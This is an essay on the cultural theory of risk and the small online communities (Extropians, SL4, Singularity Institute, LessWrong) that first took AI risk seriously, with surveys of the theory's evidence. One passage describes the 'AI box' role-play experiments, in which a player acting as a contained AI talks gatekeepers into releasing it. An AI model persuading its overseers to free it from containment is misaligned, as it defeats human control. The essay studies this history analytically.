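# Cultural theory of risk selection and the early adoption of AI risk by small communities

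## The small communities that first took AI risk seriously

The cultural theory of risk tries to explain why groups worry about some dangers and pass over others. In 1982, the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the theory, arguing that the way a group organizes itself strongly influences which dangers it singles out. They had pollution and nuclear power in mind. Early worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a good test case for the theory because, for about twenty years, a few small voluntary groups, most of them on the internet, did nearly all of the sustained worrying.

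AI risk, as these groups understood it, is the danger that AI systems more capable than people cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It is a much narrower concern than AI harm in general, which includes fraud, bias and lost jobs. The danger does not require a hostile system. Engineers can specify a system's goal badly, or the goal can shift as the system changes, and the system can then pursue it more skillfully than people can stop it. A system that outperforms people at practically everything is usually called a superintelligence. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo, a critic of this literature, notes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018) that discussion since 2001 has centered on two possibilities, a hostile superintelligence or a friendly one, and that most writers expect either the worst or the best imaginable outcome for humanity.

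### Two mailing lists

The oldest of the groups, the Extropians, grew out of a magazine. In the late summer of 1988, Max More, an English philosophy student who had moved to Los Angeles, and a friend who wrote as Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy*. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) gives the print run as 50 copies. The magazine's title was meant as the opposite of entropy, suggesting growth and order instead of decay. The Extropians were transhumanists, people who think humanity should use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging, and most were also libertarians. Their mailing list followed in 1991. *A history of transhumanist thought* (Bostrom, 2005) dates the organization behind it, the Extropy Institute, to 1992, though others put it a year earlier.

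The Extropian community was small. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) reported about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people checking the mailing list. The institute's office was upstairs in More's apartment in Marina del Rey, and More admitted that it was just scraping by. The Extropians' magazine had a larger audience. Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew some of the Extropians personally, says it had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

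Access to the list loosened over time. In June 1999 a subscriber, Harvey Newstrom, pointed out that it had once admitted only paying members and had forbidden them to copy postings to anyone else. He added that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, replied with something close to horror. By March 1997 anyone could join by sending an email, while membership of the institute itself cost $30 a year in the United States. In May 1998 *META: Extropians list to become two lists* (More, 1998) announced a split into a list open to everyone, including "anti-Extropian" subscribers, and a members-only list for people who did not want to debate the basics again. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* collects some 256,000 messages spanning twenty years.

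This list was not set up to discuss the dangers of AI. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, included artificial intelligence among the things the institute hoped to help develop, alongside longer lives, sharper minds and space settlement. Subscribers did discuss whether such machines might be dangerous, and by 1996 had covered a surprising amount of the later argument, but it was one topic among dozens.

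The list matters to the later story mostly because of its members. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who joined in 1995, remembers Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and Hal Finney as among its more thoughtful regulars. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, which they wanted to be more academically respectable and open to people of any politics. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, several times as many members as the Extropy Institute had at the time of McClellan's visit.

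Another subscriber was Eliezer Yudkowsky. Born in 1979, he had no formal education beyond school and wrote "Staring into the Singularity" as a teenager, in November 1996. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge had popularized the word "Singularity" three years earlier for the moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and forecasting breaks down. In April 1999 Yudkowsky announced an offshoot of the Extropians list for people who wanted to bring that moment about "as fast as possible", a position he later abandoned. He approved each subscriber himself. His charter, *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), recorded three standing complaints about the parent list: too little talk of what to do now, too few people with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts.

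The SL4 mailing list came next, with its first message sent on 6 February 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky held that most people cannot think coherently about technologies too many "shock levels" beyond the ones they know, and he wanted a place to discuss the most shocking level. The danger of AI became a central topic there. A subscriber's memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, describes a running dispute over whether artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous. The memoir's writer eventually agreed, but some others never did. The memoir was written more than twenty years later, and its writer is unsure who belonged to which list, so it is better evidence of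 what people argued about than of how many people were involved.

The two lists stayed close. When SL4 held its first live chat in February 2002, it borrowed the Extropy Institute's server, and Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, explained to newcomers that SL4 was a "topic focus" list and not a "free speech" one. The following month he ran the first of his "AI box" experiments, in which one person plays an AI shut inside a computer and tries, by typed messages alone, to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. Yudkowsky played the AI, and the gatekeeper released him. David McFadzean, who had helped to run the Extropians list, was the gatekeeper in a second round that July and also let the AI out, as did Carl Shulman in a third round in 2005. The experiments show that people were treating the danger as something to work on, though three volunteers from much the same circle prove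 little about real machines.

### Two institutes

On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Two months later, Goertzel traced its origins to discussions on the restricted list of 1999. The institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and according to the *Timeline of AI safety* it kept that wording until 2007. "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's term for a superhuman AI that preserves what people value. The first organization devoted to AI risk therefore began with a plan to build such an AI safely before somebody else built one carelessly. Its stated mission later shifted to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI.

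For some years the institute amounted to little more than Yudkowsky and his writing, above all *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. It hired an executive director in 2004. From 2006 it ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel helped to start. At the end of 2012 it handed over the conference and the "Singularity" name to Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a name it has kept.

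In 2005 Bostrom became founding director of the second institute, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg joined him. Bostrom had introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, for any threat that would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. The institute covered such threats generally, but its flagship topic, according to Pueyo's chronology, was the future impact of superintelligence. Oxford's backing added salaried academic posts and respectability. As late as the spring of 2012, the Oxford institute and its Californian counterpart were the only research bodies of any size devoted mainly to existential risk.

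### Two blogs

In November 2006 Hanson, by then an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human judgment and how to correct them. One of the earliest surviving copies of the site lists 21 contributors. Many were academic economists and philosophers with no known interest in superintelligence, but the list also includes Bostrom, Sandberg, Finney, Shulman and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky went on to post almost daily. He reasoned that humanity might get only one attempt at building a superhuman AI, so people would have to think it through correctly in advance, and that most people, himself included, needed practice at thinking correctly.

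At the end of 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson spent weeks arguing on the blog about how fast an AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap by a single system, while Hanson expected more gradual progress spread across the economy. This became known as the "AI-foom" debate, and it shows that these circles were not all of one mind.

LessWrong grew out of Yudkowsky's half of Overcoming Bias. He launched it in February 2009, seeded with his old posts, and opened posting to other users in March. Readers could vote posts and comments up or down. The site's declared purpose was better reasoning, and its users came to call themselves rationalists. LessWrong later became closely identified with AI risk, but according to Rice it began with a ban on discussing the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI.

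Much of its growth came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in February 2010, in which the hero thinks like a scientist. When MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first heard of it, four named the story. Readers also began to meet in person. The memoir's writer moved to Berkeley, California, shared a house with another SL4 veteran, and found that "rationalists" were now people one could see at weekend parties. In 2011 and 2012 members set up a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, to teach the skills the site promoted.

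The same few dozen people appear in these communities from the Extropians to LessWrong, and members repeatedly left one forum to found a narrower or better-run one. These lists, blogs and institutes are the early carriers, the communities that kept AI risk under discussion from the 1990s until about 2014.

### How the concern left home

The 2014 boundary is approximate. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the start of the mainstream period to 2013, and in 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had already announced a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. But the events that brought in people with no tie to the lists happened within about nine months. Pueyo gives this chronology. In April 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell published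 an article warning that dismissing superintelligence as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. In May the Future of Life Institute opened, with scientists, AI engineers and company heads among its founders and advisers. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* appeared in July and became a bestseller. In October Elon Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat.

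In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter, signed by many recognized AI researchers, that called research on making AI systems robust and beneficial "both important and timely". The wording was mild enough that a researcher could sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone. An accompanying document went a little further, stating that few would confidently put the chance of building machines that surpass people at most mental tasks at nearly zero. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. OpenAI was founded later that year with support from him and Sam Altman.

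### Thinking of a danger, adopting it, persuading others

The idea of AI risk is old, and individuals developed it without a community. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines might come to rule over people, and the statistician I. J. Good described in 1965 a machine that designs ever better machines. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the consequences, but nobody formed one.

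A group adopts a danger when its members treat it as their own concern, return to it year after year, argue over the details, and devote money and careers to it. The SL4 mailing list and the Singularity Institute did this from 2000 onward.

Persuading others means winning over people who have no obligations to the group, such as the researchers who signed the 2015 letter. That depended on a book from a university press, famous allies and Musk's money, none of which SL4 had in 2000.

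The origin of the idea, its adoption by small communities and its later popularity may need different explanations. The fact that Good had the idea does not explain why a mailing list took it up 35 years later, and a bestseller published in 2014 cannot explain a commitment that was already 14 years old. Many people encountered the idea and did not pursue it. In 2008 and 2009, the main professional society for AI researchers in the United States convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. The panelists knew far more about existing AI than most SL4 subscribers. They were largely skeptical that machines would improve themselves explosively, though some recommended more research. The question here is why hobbyists, students and a few philosophers and economists adopted an idea that most of these professionals doubted. Answering it would not show whether the danger is real, because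 people can have good or bad reasons for a belief whether or not it is true.

There are four ways to interpret the small communities that first took AI risk seriously. The first is that they were a sect, which Douglas and Wildavsky define as a voluntary group of formal equals with a clear boundary against outsiders, and that they fixed on a catastrophe as sects tend to. The second is that they were individualists who loved markets and technology. If so, their alarm counts against cultural theory, which would expect such people to welcome advanced AI. The third is that they were insiders, close enough to the technology industry's money and power that the worry suited their position. The fourth is that they saw a real danger before others did because they were among the few people looking.

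## How Douglas and Wildavsky say groups choose their dangers

Douglas and Wildavsky (1982) begin *Risk and Culture* with a puzzle about the Lele, a people of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Lele lived with fevers, leprosy, ulcers and parasites, yet they chose only three dangers to worry about and act on: barrenness, bronchitis and lightning. Douglas thought Americans chose their dangers in much the same way, though a visitor might attribute the Lele's choices to poor medical knowledge. Fardon's biography *Mary Douglas* treats her early research in central Africa as one source of her later theories.

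Americans in the 1970s lived longer than earlier generations but felt less safe. *Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) summarizes Douglas and Wildavsky's argument that if deadly hazards had become rarer, the growing sense of danger must have had a social origin. Pollution seemed to fit this argument. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who reviewed their book for The New York Review of Books in 1982, accepted that pollution had often been worse before 1965, when popular agitation about it began to spread. Nuclear power had gone from a source of hope to a source of dread in about two decades. Wildavsky, then president of the Russell Sage Foundation in New York, was baffled by the anger and invited Douglas to work on it with him. In a late lecture, *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory*, she recalled, "I had a theory that applied to Africa," while he wanted one for political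 activists in California.

In a companion paper, *Pollution as Moral Coercion*, Wildavsky (1982) argued that evidence alone cannot explain which dangers people choose to worry about. Countless things might hurt us, and nobody can attend to more than a few, so everybody ignores most dangers. People with access to the same facts, even experts, disagree about which ones deserve attention, so the facts alone do not settle the question. Their disagreements also follow a pattern. People who worry most about attack from abroad tend to worry less about pollution at home, and those who want strong measures against street crime are seldom as troubled by unequal incomes. Wildavsky concluded that people select the dangers that help them defend the way they want to live. The pattern suggests that values matter but does not show where they come from. Cultural theory's distinctive claim is that they come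 from the way people organize themselves.

### Danger and blame

In *Risk and Blame*, Douglas (1992) describes three ways mourners might explain a woman's death. They may decide that she broke a taboo or offended the ancestors. The remedy is a purification ritual, and everyone else learns to keep the rules. They may decide that a rival's magic was stronger than hers, in which case nobody is much shocked, and her kin seek compensation or revenge. Or they may conclude that an enemy of the community killed her, probably a hidden traitor, and set out to find and punish the culprit. Communities tend to favor one kind of explanation, and each kind, repeated over many deaths, helps sustain a particular kind of community.

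Douglas called this the forensic use of danger, borrowing a word from the law courts. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that contact with women would make their cattle sicken and die. Cattle did sicken and die, so the danger was real, but the explanation also kept men's and women's work apart. Another Hima rule required anyone who had eaten vegetables to fast for twelve hours and take a purge before drinking milk, to protect the cows. Nearby farmers ate vegetables every day, so they could not keep cattle, which left the herding to the Hima. Tansey and O'Riordan repeat another case from the book. Fourteenth-century Europeans had long put up with foul water, and it became a political matter only when they began persecuting the Jews and accused them of poisoning the wells.

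A shared danger also lets members warn anyone who breaks the rules that the whole community will suffer for it, a threat Douglas described as "a weapon for mutual coercion". She thought that dangers come up spontaneously, not by plan, in arguments about how to live, and that they fall into regular patterns according to the kind of community people are trying to maintain. She once believed that every community must blame somebody, but the anthropologist Michael Thompson changed her mind with his accounts of Buddhist Sherpas in Nepal, who seemed to manage without blame by working hard at reconciliation.

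### Grid and group

To say which communities will favor which dangers, Douglas sorted communities by two measures, group and grid. Group is how strongly people are bound into a unit with a clear boundary between members and outsiders. It is weak in a parish whose members come to church once a year and strong in a monastery whose members devote their whole lives to it. Grid is how far rank, role and rules prescribe what a person may do. She took the idea of grid from Basil Bernstein's studies of English families. In some homes, where grid was stronger, children went to bed in order of age, youngest first, and nobody could argue. In others, each child negotiated a bedtime and the parents had to give reasons.

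Each measure can be weak or strong, which gives four types.

| Type | Group | Grid | Example | Dangers that members tend to single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | Strong | A military regiment | Crime, disorder, foreign attack, any change in the social structure |
| Individualism | Weak | Weak | Traders in a market | Regulation and other limits on free dealing |
| Sect | Strong | Weak | A utopian commune | Vast, irreversible harm caused by powerful institutions outside |
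| Fatalism | Weak | Strong | Prisoners, the very poor | None in particular, since misfortune is a matter of luck |

Writers use different names for the types. Douglas later called hierarchies "positional", because the older word annoyed radicals, and she called sects "enclaves". Many others call sects "egalitarian". Douglas called members of the fatalist type "isolates", and her examples included the Queen of England, who was constrained by protocol. Isolates take little part in public arguments about risk, so most of the theory concerns the other three types.

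In the theory, the fears in the table follow from how each group is organized. People in hierarchies trust the experts their own institutions have approved, and they expect later generations to correct any mistakes, as they have corrected their predecessors'. Individualists see risk as opportunity, since without uncertainty nobody could earn a reward for guessing right, and they expect markets to find solutions that no one can foresee. Wildavsky used these attitudes to explain why communists and capitalists were both keen on large technologies. Sects distrust the same technologies because they distrust the big, unequal organizations that build them. Manuel Klausner, a lawyer who commented on Wildavsky's paper from a libertarian position, doubted that fears matched organization so closely. He thought a libertarian could consistently be a "doomsdayer", as long as they did not propose to avert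 doom by force.

Individualists and members of sects are easy to confuse, because both dislike being told what to do. In *Culture and the Study of Politics*, Selle (1991) quotes Wildavsky's distinction between them. Individualists want less authority so that people can differ more, whereas members of a sect reject authority so that people will differ less. A group without bosses could be either type. To tell which, an observer has to look at whether the group has a firm boundary and how it responds when some members become much richer or more influential than others.

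Douglas and Wildavsky group hierarchies and markets together as the center of American society, meaning the government departments and companies that hold power. The border consists of the voluntary groups that criticize the center from outside. They titled two of their chapters "The Center is Complacent" and "The Border is Alarmed". They attribute the border's growth in the 1960s and 1970s to the Vietnam War and Watergate, which had damaged trust in the center, and, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary, to an increase in affluent, college-educated citizens.

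### Why a sect needs a catastrophe

People choose to join a sect and can choose to leave. A government can fine or jail those who break its rules, and an employer can withhold pay. Sect leaders have rejected the wider society, so, as Douglas points out, they cannot use its law to punish a troublesome member. They can only expel the person, which works against their aim of keeping members.

Equality weakens their position further. Voluntary groups often start among friends or neighbors who have no ranks to inherit, and they adopt equality partly for lack of any other arrangement. Anyone who tries to lead risks being accused of freeloading or of splitting the group, Douglas wrote in a 2007 essay in *The American Interest*. Some sects leave decisions to chance, some follow a charismatic person who claims to have advice directly from God, and others expect their leaders to remain almost invisible.

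The boundary is therefore the only strong thing a sect has, and its members strengthen it by describing the outside world as wicked and dangerous. That makes leaving feel like betrayal and gives members a common purpose without anyone having to issue orders. In a passage that Hacking quotes, Douglas and Wildavsky wrote that each member needs the others to agree on "an image of threatening evil on a cosmic scale". The idea of global, irreversible damage suits that purpose. Religious sects can warn of God's punishment, and secular ones can warn of nature's. According to Tansey and O'Riordan, the promise of a glorious future for deserving members can also bind a sect, so hope may hold members together much as fear does.

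Wildavsky added a reason why the danger has to be so large. People can repair a broken machine or replace a faulty technology, but when the threat is to human life, small adjustments look pointless and only changing the whole society seems enough. Such a threat is also very hard to disprove, since harm that hasn't happened yet may still happen. He called this habit of bringing immense future risks into the present the "Armageddon complex", and he thought its spread in the United States was a direct result of the growing strength of sects.

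The arrangement is unstable. Members regard one another as equal and good, so they have no settled procedure for a serious quarrel and are astonished when one breaks out. The losers leave and form a new group, sometimes around a kind of pollution nobody had noticed before. Douglas and Wildavsky also argue that the closer the public comes to sharing a sect's views, the faster the sect moves on to new demands. Hacking found much of this attractive but thought they had made some "all too quick leaps", especially to the conclusion that sects have to keep expanding.

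Douglas and Wildavsky base much of their argument on two pairs of groups. The Amish of Pennsylvania and the Hutterites of South Dakota and Alberta both descend from the Anabaptists, Protestant radicals of the sixteenth century. In this pair, the Amish are the sect. They choose their leaders by lot, refuse modern tools, keep rubber off their buggy wheels and favor natural cures. When they ran short of land, they split angrily into stricter and more relaxed branches. Among the Hutterites everyone has a status. They buy the best modern equipment and send the seriously ill to the best clinics. When a Hutterite community reaches 150 people, it divides in two. Both halves pack their belongings, then draw lots to decide which half leaves. The contrast is striking because the two groups share so much else, but it is only one pair, and the Hutterites are a strange choice for the less equal side, since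 they own their property in common.

The other pair comes from American environmentalism. The Sierra Club, an old conservation society, had become more hierarchical. A vigorous leader expanded it quickly, and longtime members feared that it would lose its character. They won a vote, and the leader left to found Friends of the Earth, which was officially egalitarian and campaigned against pollution. The Sierra Club went back to hiking and protecting wilderness. The same movement, with much the same information, produced two organizations with different concerns. This case is weaker evidence about causation, because the departing leader may already have wanted to fight pollution and built an organization to suit the fight, in which case the concern shaped the group.

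Later research supported part of the mechanism but also showed its limits. Steve Rayner studied extreme Maoist groups in London and found that leaders organized disruptive protests because clashes with the authorities reliably rallied the members. Emmanuel Sivan, however, studied fundamentalist groups in Israel that were small, closed, religious and egalitarian but had the support of the society around them, which gave money for their young members' education and exempted them from military service. These groups had no need to condemn that society as evil, and their leaders did not worry much about defection. In her lecture, Douglas admitted that enclaves are far more varied than she had assumed and said that the type needed a new study.

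Put together, the theory yields six predictions that an observer could check on any group:

1. Members of a voluntary, bounded group without ranks will single out dangers that are vast, irreversible and hard to disprove, and will give less attention to local or repairable ones.
2. They will trace the danger to a moral fault in outsiders, such as greed or ambition, and above all to large companies and governments.
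3. They will ask for a change in how society is organized, usually toward smaller and more equal institutions, and will regard technical repairs as inadequate.
4. Authority inside the group will be weak or disputed. Quarrels will end in splits, and the breakaway groups will take up new dangers or stricter versions of the old one.
5. People in hierarchies and markets who have the same information will play the danger down.
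6. Concerns will change when organization changes. A group that acquires ranks and fixed procedures will turn to more limited problems, and a group that remains a sect will raise its demands as the public comes to agree with it.

### Is the argument circular?

An observer who calls a group a sect because its members talk of doom cannot then explain that talk by saying the group is a sect. The anthropologist Åsa Boholm raised this objection in 1996, and the psychologist Sander van der Linden raised it again in 2015 in a critique of cultural cognition, a later version of the theory that relies on surveys. An observer can avoid the problem by measuring the group's organization first, without looking at its beliefs. In 1985 Jonathan Gross and Rayner showed how this might be done, using an imaginary dispute over the site of a nuclear plant. Their measures included the share of members' time spent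 in the group and the frequency of meetings. They conceded that such figures would be extremely difficult to collect, but some facts about a group are much easier to establish, such as who may join, who can expel whom and how many people have left.

Boholm also objected to the theory's functionalism, which means explaining something by the benefit it brings to a group. A common enemy may well hold a sect together, but only once the members believe in the enemy, so this benefit cannot by itself explain how they came to believe. Douglas's remark that dangers enter the discussion spontaneously rules out a plot but does not explain the belief either. Douglas continued to use functionalist explanations. In an encyclopedia entry on her work, Spickard describes her book *How Institutions Think* (1986) as a "neofunctionalist" account of the social origin of ideas.

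One possible cause is that some groups last longer than others. Groups form around many dangers, and those with a small, fixable problem may solve it or lose interest and dissolve, while those with a limitless problem carry on. After some years, most surviving voluntary groups would be worried about catastrophes, even if no group's organization had changed anyone's mind. This version is easier to defend than the original, but it is a smaller claim because it explains which groups last and doesn't explain why their first members found the danger convincing.

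### Weak results in surveys

Karl Dake, a student of Wildavsky's, turned the theory into a questionnaire. People rated how much they agreed with statements typical of hierarchy, individualism or egalitarianism (which the theory connects with sects), and then rated a list of social problems. Wildavsky and Dake reported promising results from an American sample in 1990. The Swedish psychologist Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, pointed out that Dake had reported only correlations between single outlooks and single problems, and had left out hazards with no significant correlation.

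Other researchers found much less. They usually report the share of the variation in people's answers that the outlooks explain. Sjöberg's review of later surveys, most of them European, put the figure at about 5 percent, or 7 percent after allowing for the unreliability of the questions. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris gave Dake's questionnaire to 1,022 people in France and got 6 percent at most. *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) reports the best result, at most 14 percent, from a survey of 201 people in Norfolk, England. The rival psychometric approach, in which people rate qualities of the hazard itself, such as whether exposure is voluntary or whether many would die at once, explained as much as 50 percent in some cases.

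Part of that gap exists because asking people whether a hazard could kill many at once is already close to asking how risky it is. Sjöberg grants that Dake's outlooks are much more distinct from risk in meaning. Marris and colleagues also found that each outlook was weakly associated with the pattern of worries that the theory predicts.

In an American study, Sjöberg gave Dake's original scales to 141 members of a church organization in Fresno, California, and found correlations similar to Dake's. Egalitarian answers went with concern about dangers from technology (a correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less strongly with concern about nuclear war and annihilation (0.20). The second correlation is low for a theory in which egalitarian groups are especially concerned with the end of the world. The hierarchy and individualism scales were related to the 36 problems in almost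 the same way, and both showed nearly the opposite pattern to an ordinary scale of liberal opinion. In this sample, the questionnaire seems to have separated left from right but not supporters of hierarchy from supporters of markets. The sample was small and mostly white, with an average age of nearly 52, so it cannot settle the matter for Americans generally.

Defenders of the theory reply that such surveys test the wrong thing. Tansey and O'Riordan argue that Douglas's types describe social settings, and that treating them as four kinds of personality goes against her own warnings. The theory's defenders disagree about how settings affect people. Douglas thought that a person seeks out similar settings, so that someone from a hierarchical family will choose a hierarchical job. Rayner thought that people move between settings and change their arguments as they go. In one hospital, he found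 surgeons working in a competitive, individualist culture and the radiation protection officer in a rule-bound hierarchy. If Rayner is right, a questionnaire filled in at home will miss most of these changes.

In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, by contrast, the legal scholar Dan Kahan defends measuring outlooks in individuals. He argues that a departure from Douglas and Wildavsky's theory does not matter if the measure helps explain why individuals see risks differently.

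The survey results count against any claim that cultural outlooks explain most of what people fear. They are less relevant to the claim in *Risk and Culture* about small protest groups, because few respondents in a general survey belong to one. To address this, Marris and colleagues recruited a second sample, closer to what the theory describes, through existing organizations such as the Scouts, a Chamber of Commerce and a group called Greenhouse. But if surveys cannot test the theory, it rests on case studies, and Tansey and O'Riordan themselves complain that there are too few of those.

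### Hostility to environmentalists

Many readers took *Risk and Culture* as an attack on the environmental movement. Langdon Winner, a political theorist who writes on technology, reviewed it for *The New York Times* in August 1982 under the headline "Pollution as Delusion". The publisher's page for the book still quotes the newspaper's book review, which said Douglas and Wildavsky suggest that people's complaints about hazards "should never be taken at face value". Wildavsky's paper of the same year, published in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, did little to calm such readers. It advised libertarians that accusations of widespread pollution were an attack on their way of life.

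Douglas eventually conceded much of the point. In the American Interest essay, she wrote that she had begun with a negative view of enclaves and that Wildavsky felt disdain for the activists of the time. She called this awkward because she and Wildavsky were promoting the method as a way to correct for investigators' biases. She added that Wildavsky prided himself on being an individualist.

The bias does not refute the theory, because a prejudiced observer can still be right about how a group works. The book is also not entirely one-sided, since Douglas and Wildavsky warn that a center that ignored "the sayings of shaggy prophets" would lose its power to reform. But a fair use of the theory has to examine the center too. If organization explains why activists are alarmed, it should also explain why officials and company directors are calm. Observers who apply the theory only to people they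 already think are mistaken are using it to dismiss them politely.

### Some dangers are real

Hacking's main complaint was that the book pays too little attention to the difference between imaginary and actual harm. Vegetables in a herder's stomach do not generally make cows ill, he wrote, whereas most modern pollutants cause discomfort or disease. He gave the example of a plant on an island in the Thames, near London, that processed liquefied natural gas. A British government report of 1978 put the chance of an accident there killing more than 1,500 people at one in a thousand per year. Sociology is not needed to explain why people living nearby might be afraid. New technologies also keep creating new dangers, so a sudden rise in concern may follow a sudden change in the world. Hacking thought the new arms race explained the antinuclear protests of 1982 better than anthropology could.

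Douglas and Wildavsky both denied that they thought the dangers unreal. Wildavsky wrote that he was not suggesting that physical pollution presented no difficulty, but the same paper calls the increase in environmental and human damage "nonexistent" and attributes blanket condemnation of pollution almost entirely to politics. Hacking's criticism is fair against that passage. Douglas was more careful, later proposing to replace "social construction" of risk with "social construal", since people have to interpret evidence even when the danger is entirely real. Hacking's criticism has less force against her statement, because the cattle of the Hima really did die, and she was asking why the Hima blamed women for it.

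The criticism also matters for method, because a group's organization is needed to explain its concern about a danger only to the extent that the strength of the evidence doesn't fully explain it. Anyone who uses the theory therefore has to ask how good the case for the danger was at the time and who was in a position to know it. Hacking even suggested that a world of fast-changing technology may need border groups to notice new dangers.

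### What a case study can test

By following one group over many years, researchers can check several things that surveys miss, the most useful being the order of events. The theory gains support if people formed a bounded group of equals before they took up a catastrophe. If they came together because they already believed in the catastrophe, the group may have sustained the belief, but it did not select the danger. Founding documents, membership rules and dated messages can often show which came first.

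A case study can also compare people who knew the same facts but lived under different social arrangements. Comparing the Sierra Club with Friends of the Earth does this roughly, and the comparison is stronger if the observer can follow people who moved between organizations. People who left a group are especially informative because the theory implies that the remaining members will treat them as traitors. A group whose critics stay on good terms with it, or keep arguing inside it, therefore fits the theory poorly.

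According to the theory, a group with open membership, tolerance for dissent and no hostility to business or government should not spend years worrying about the end of the world. A group that did would be clear evidence against it, because the group's organization would be a bad explanation of its fear. Defenders could always rescue the theory by relabeling the group afterward, so the observer has to decide what type it is from its rules and conduct before looking at its beliefs. Because of Sivan's findings in Israel, the observer should also record how the surrounding society treated the group. A sect with wealthy friends or government support has less reason to condemn the center, and its leaders have less to fear from members who might leave.

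## The case that the early AI risk circles were a sect

The early AI risk groups could not make their members stay. Subscribers to a mailing list could stop reading at any time, and the Singularity Institute had very little money to pay people. According to cultural theory, a voluntary group of equals in that position needs a danger bad enough to make leaving feel like desertion, and few dangers are worse than the end of humanity. Good, Vinge and much science fiction had already supplied the idea. On the sect reading, the groups adopted it and kept it for years because it held them together.

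This reading draws on two sources. Critics of Silicon Valley and scholars of religion have noticed that talk of AI doom sounds like talk of the Last Judgment, but they compare the beliefs and seldom discuss how the groups were organized, such as who could join a mailing list or remove others from it. The claim that the groups' organization led them to the belief is an inference from Douglas and Wildavsky, whose book came out six years before the first issue of *Extropy* and so could not have discussed these groups.

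### How well the beliefs fit

The circles' beliefs fit the sect pattern best on the size of the danger. Bostrom defines existential risk as vast and irreversible, and the fact that no such catastrophe has happened yet can't disprove it. Yudkowsky's argument that people might get only one attempt at a superhuman AI also leaves little room for learning by small repairs. Wildavsky would have recognized this attitude as the Armageddon complex.

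The theory also leads one to expect a few people who see the danger and a complacent world that does not. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, interviewed ten people connected with its stranger offshoots for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (*Asterisk*, August 2025). Brennan writes that the community grew up around the Sequences, a long series of posts by Yudkowsky with an implicit promise that readers who learn to think better can join a small elite shaping the future of humanity. One interviewee, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, described a belief among rationalists that society has "really bad behaviors, like developing self-improving AI", and that its ordinary ways of deciding what is true, including trust in scientific experts, are also bad.

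Small groups need some account of why they are small. Rayner (1979) observed in his doctoral thesis on the British far left, *The Classification and Dynamics of Sectarian Forms of Organisation*, that religious sects excuse their smallness by calling themselves the elect, and Marxist sects by calling themselves the vanguard.

Some members also felt a duty to act. Mike Blume, who lived in the first rationalist group house, told Brennan that when he was tired in the morning, he reminded himself that the "lightcone", the community's word for the future of the observable universe, depended on his getting out of bed. Brennan adds that people who expect extinction soon can find it hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist. Some LessWrong users disliked this pressure. One complained that more and more people there thought they were ethically obliged to sacrifice their lives to building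 Friendly AI.

The early AI risk circles fit the description of a sect less well on blame and remedy. The Singularity Institute proposed almost nothing except a technical fix, which a sect should consider hopeless under cultural theory. In its first years it also had hardly anyone to blame, because no large company was close to building the machine its founders feared.

### Comparisons with religion

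Douglas and Wildavsky expected border groups to unite around a doctrine, usually "a transcendent religious or moral precept", in the words of Kirkus Reviews. Critics were comparing the hopes of these circles with theology well before the public argument about AI began. In Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), a blogger who had been attacking extravagant claims for technology for some years wrote that theologians never managed to reconcile God's perfections. For example, a being that can do anything can hardly know everything in advance. The blogger thought that a humanity with godlike powers would face the same problem.

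The scholar of religion Robert Geraci made an academic version of the comparison. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, written by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies for an essay contest among effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), quotes him at length. Early Jews and Christians who felt alienated from the world around them expected God to end history, make a new world and raise them in glorified bodies. Geraci found the same sequence in popular science books on robotics and AI, in which evolution rather than God guarantees the new world, and people upload their minds into machines to enjoy a virtual paradise. But he mainly describes hope. His writers thought the happy ending was certain, whereas Yudkowsky thought disaster was likely unless somebody worked to prevent it. A promised paradise can also hold a sect together, but its members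 need to do less than they would if they might avert a catastrophe.

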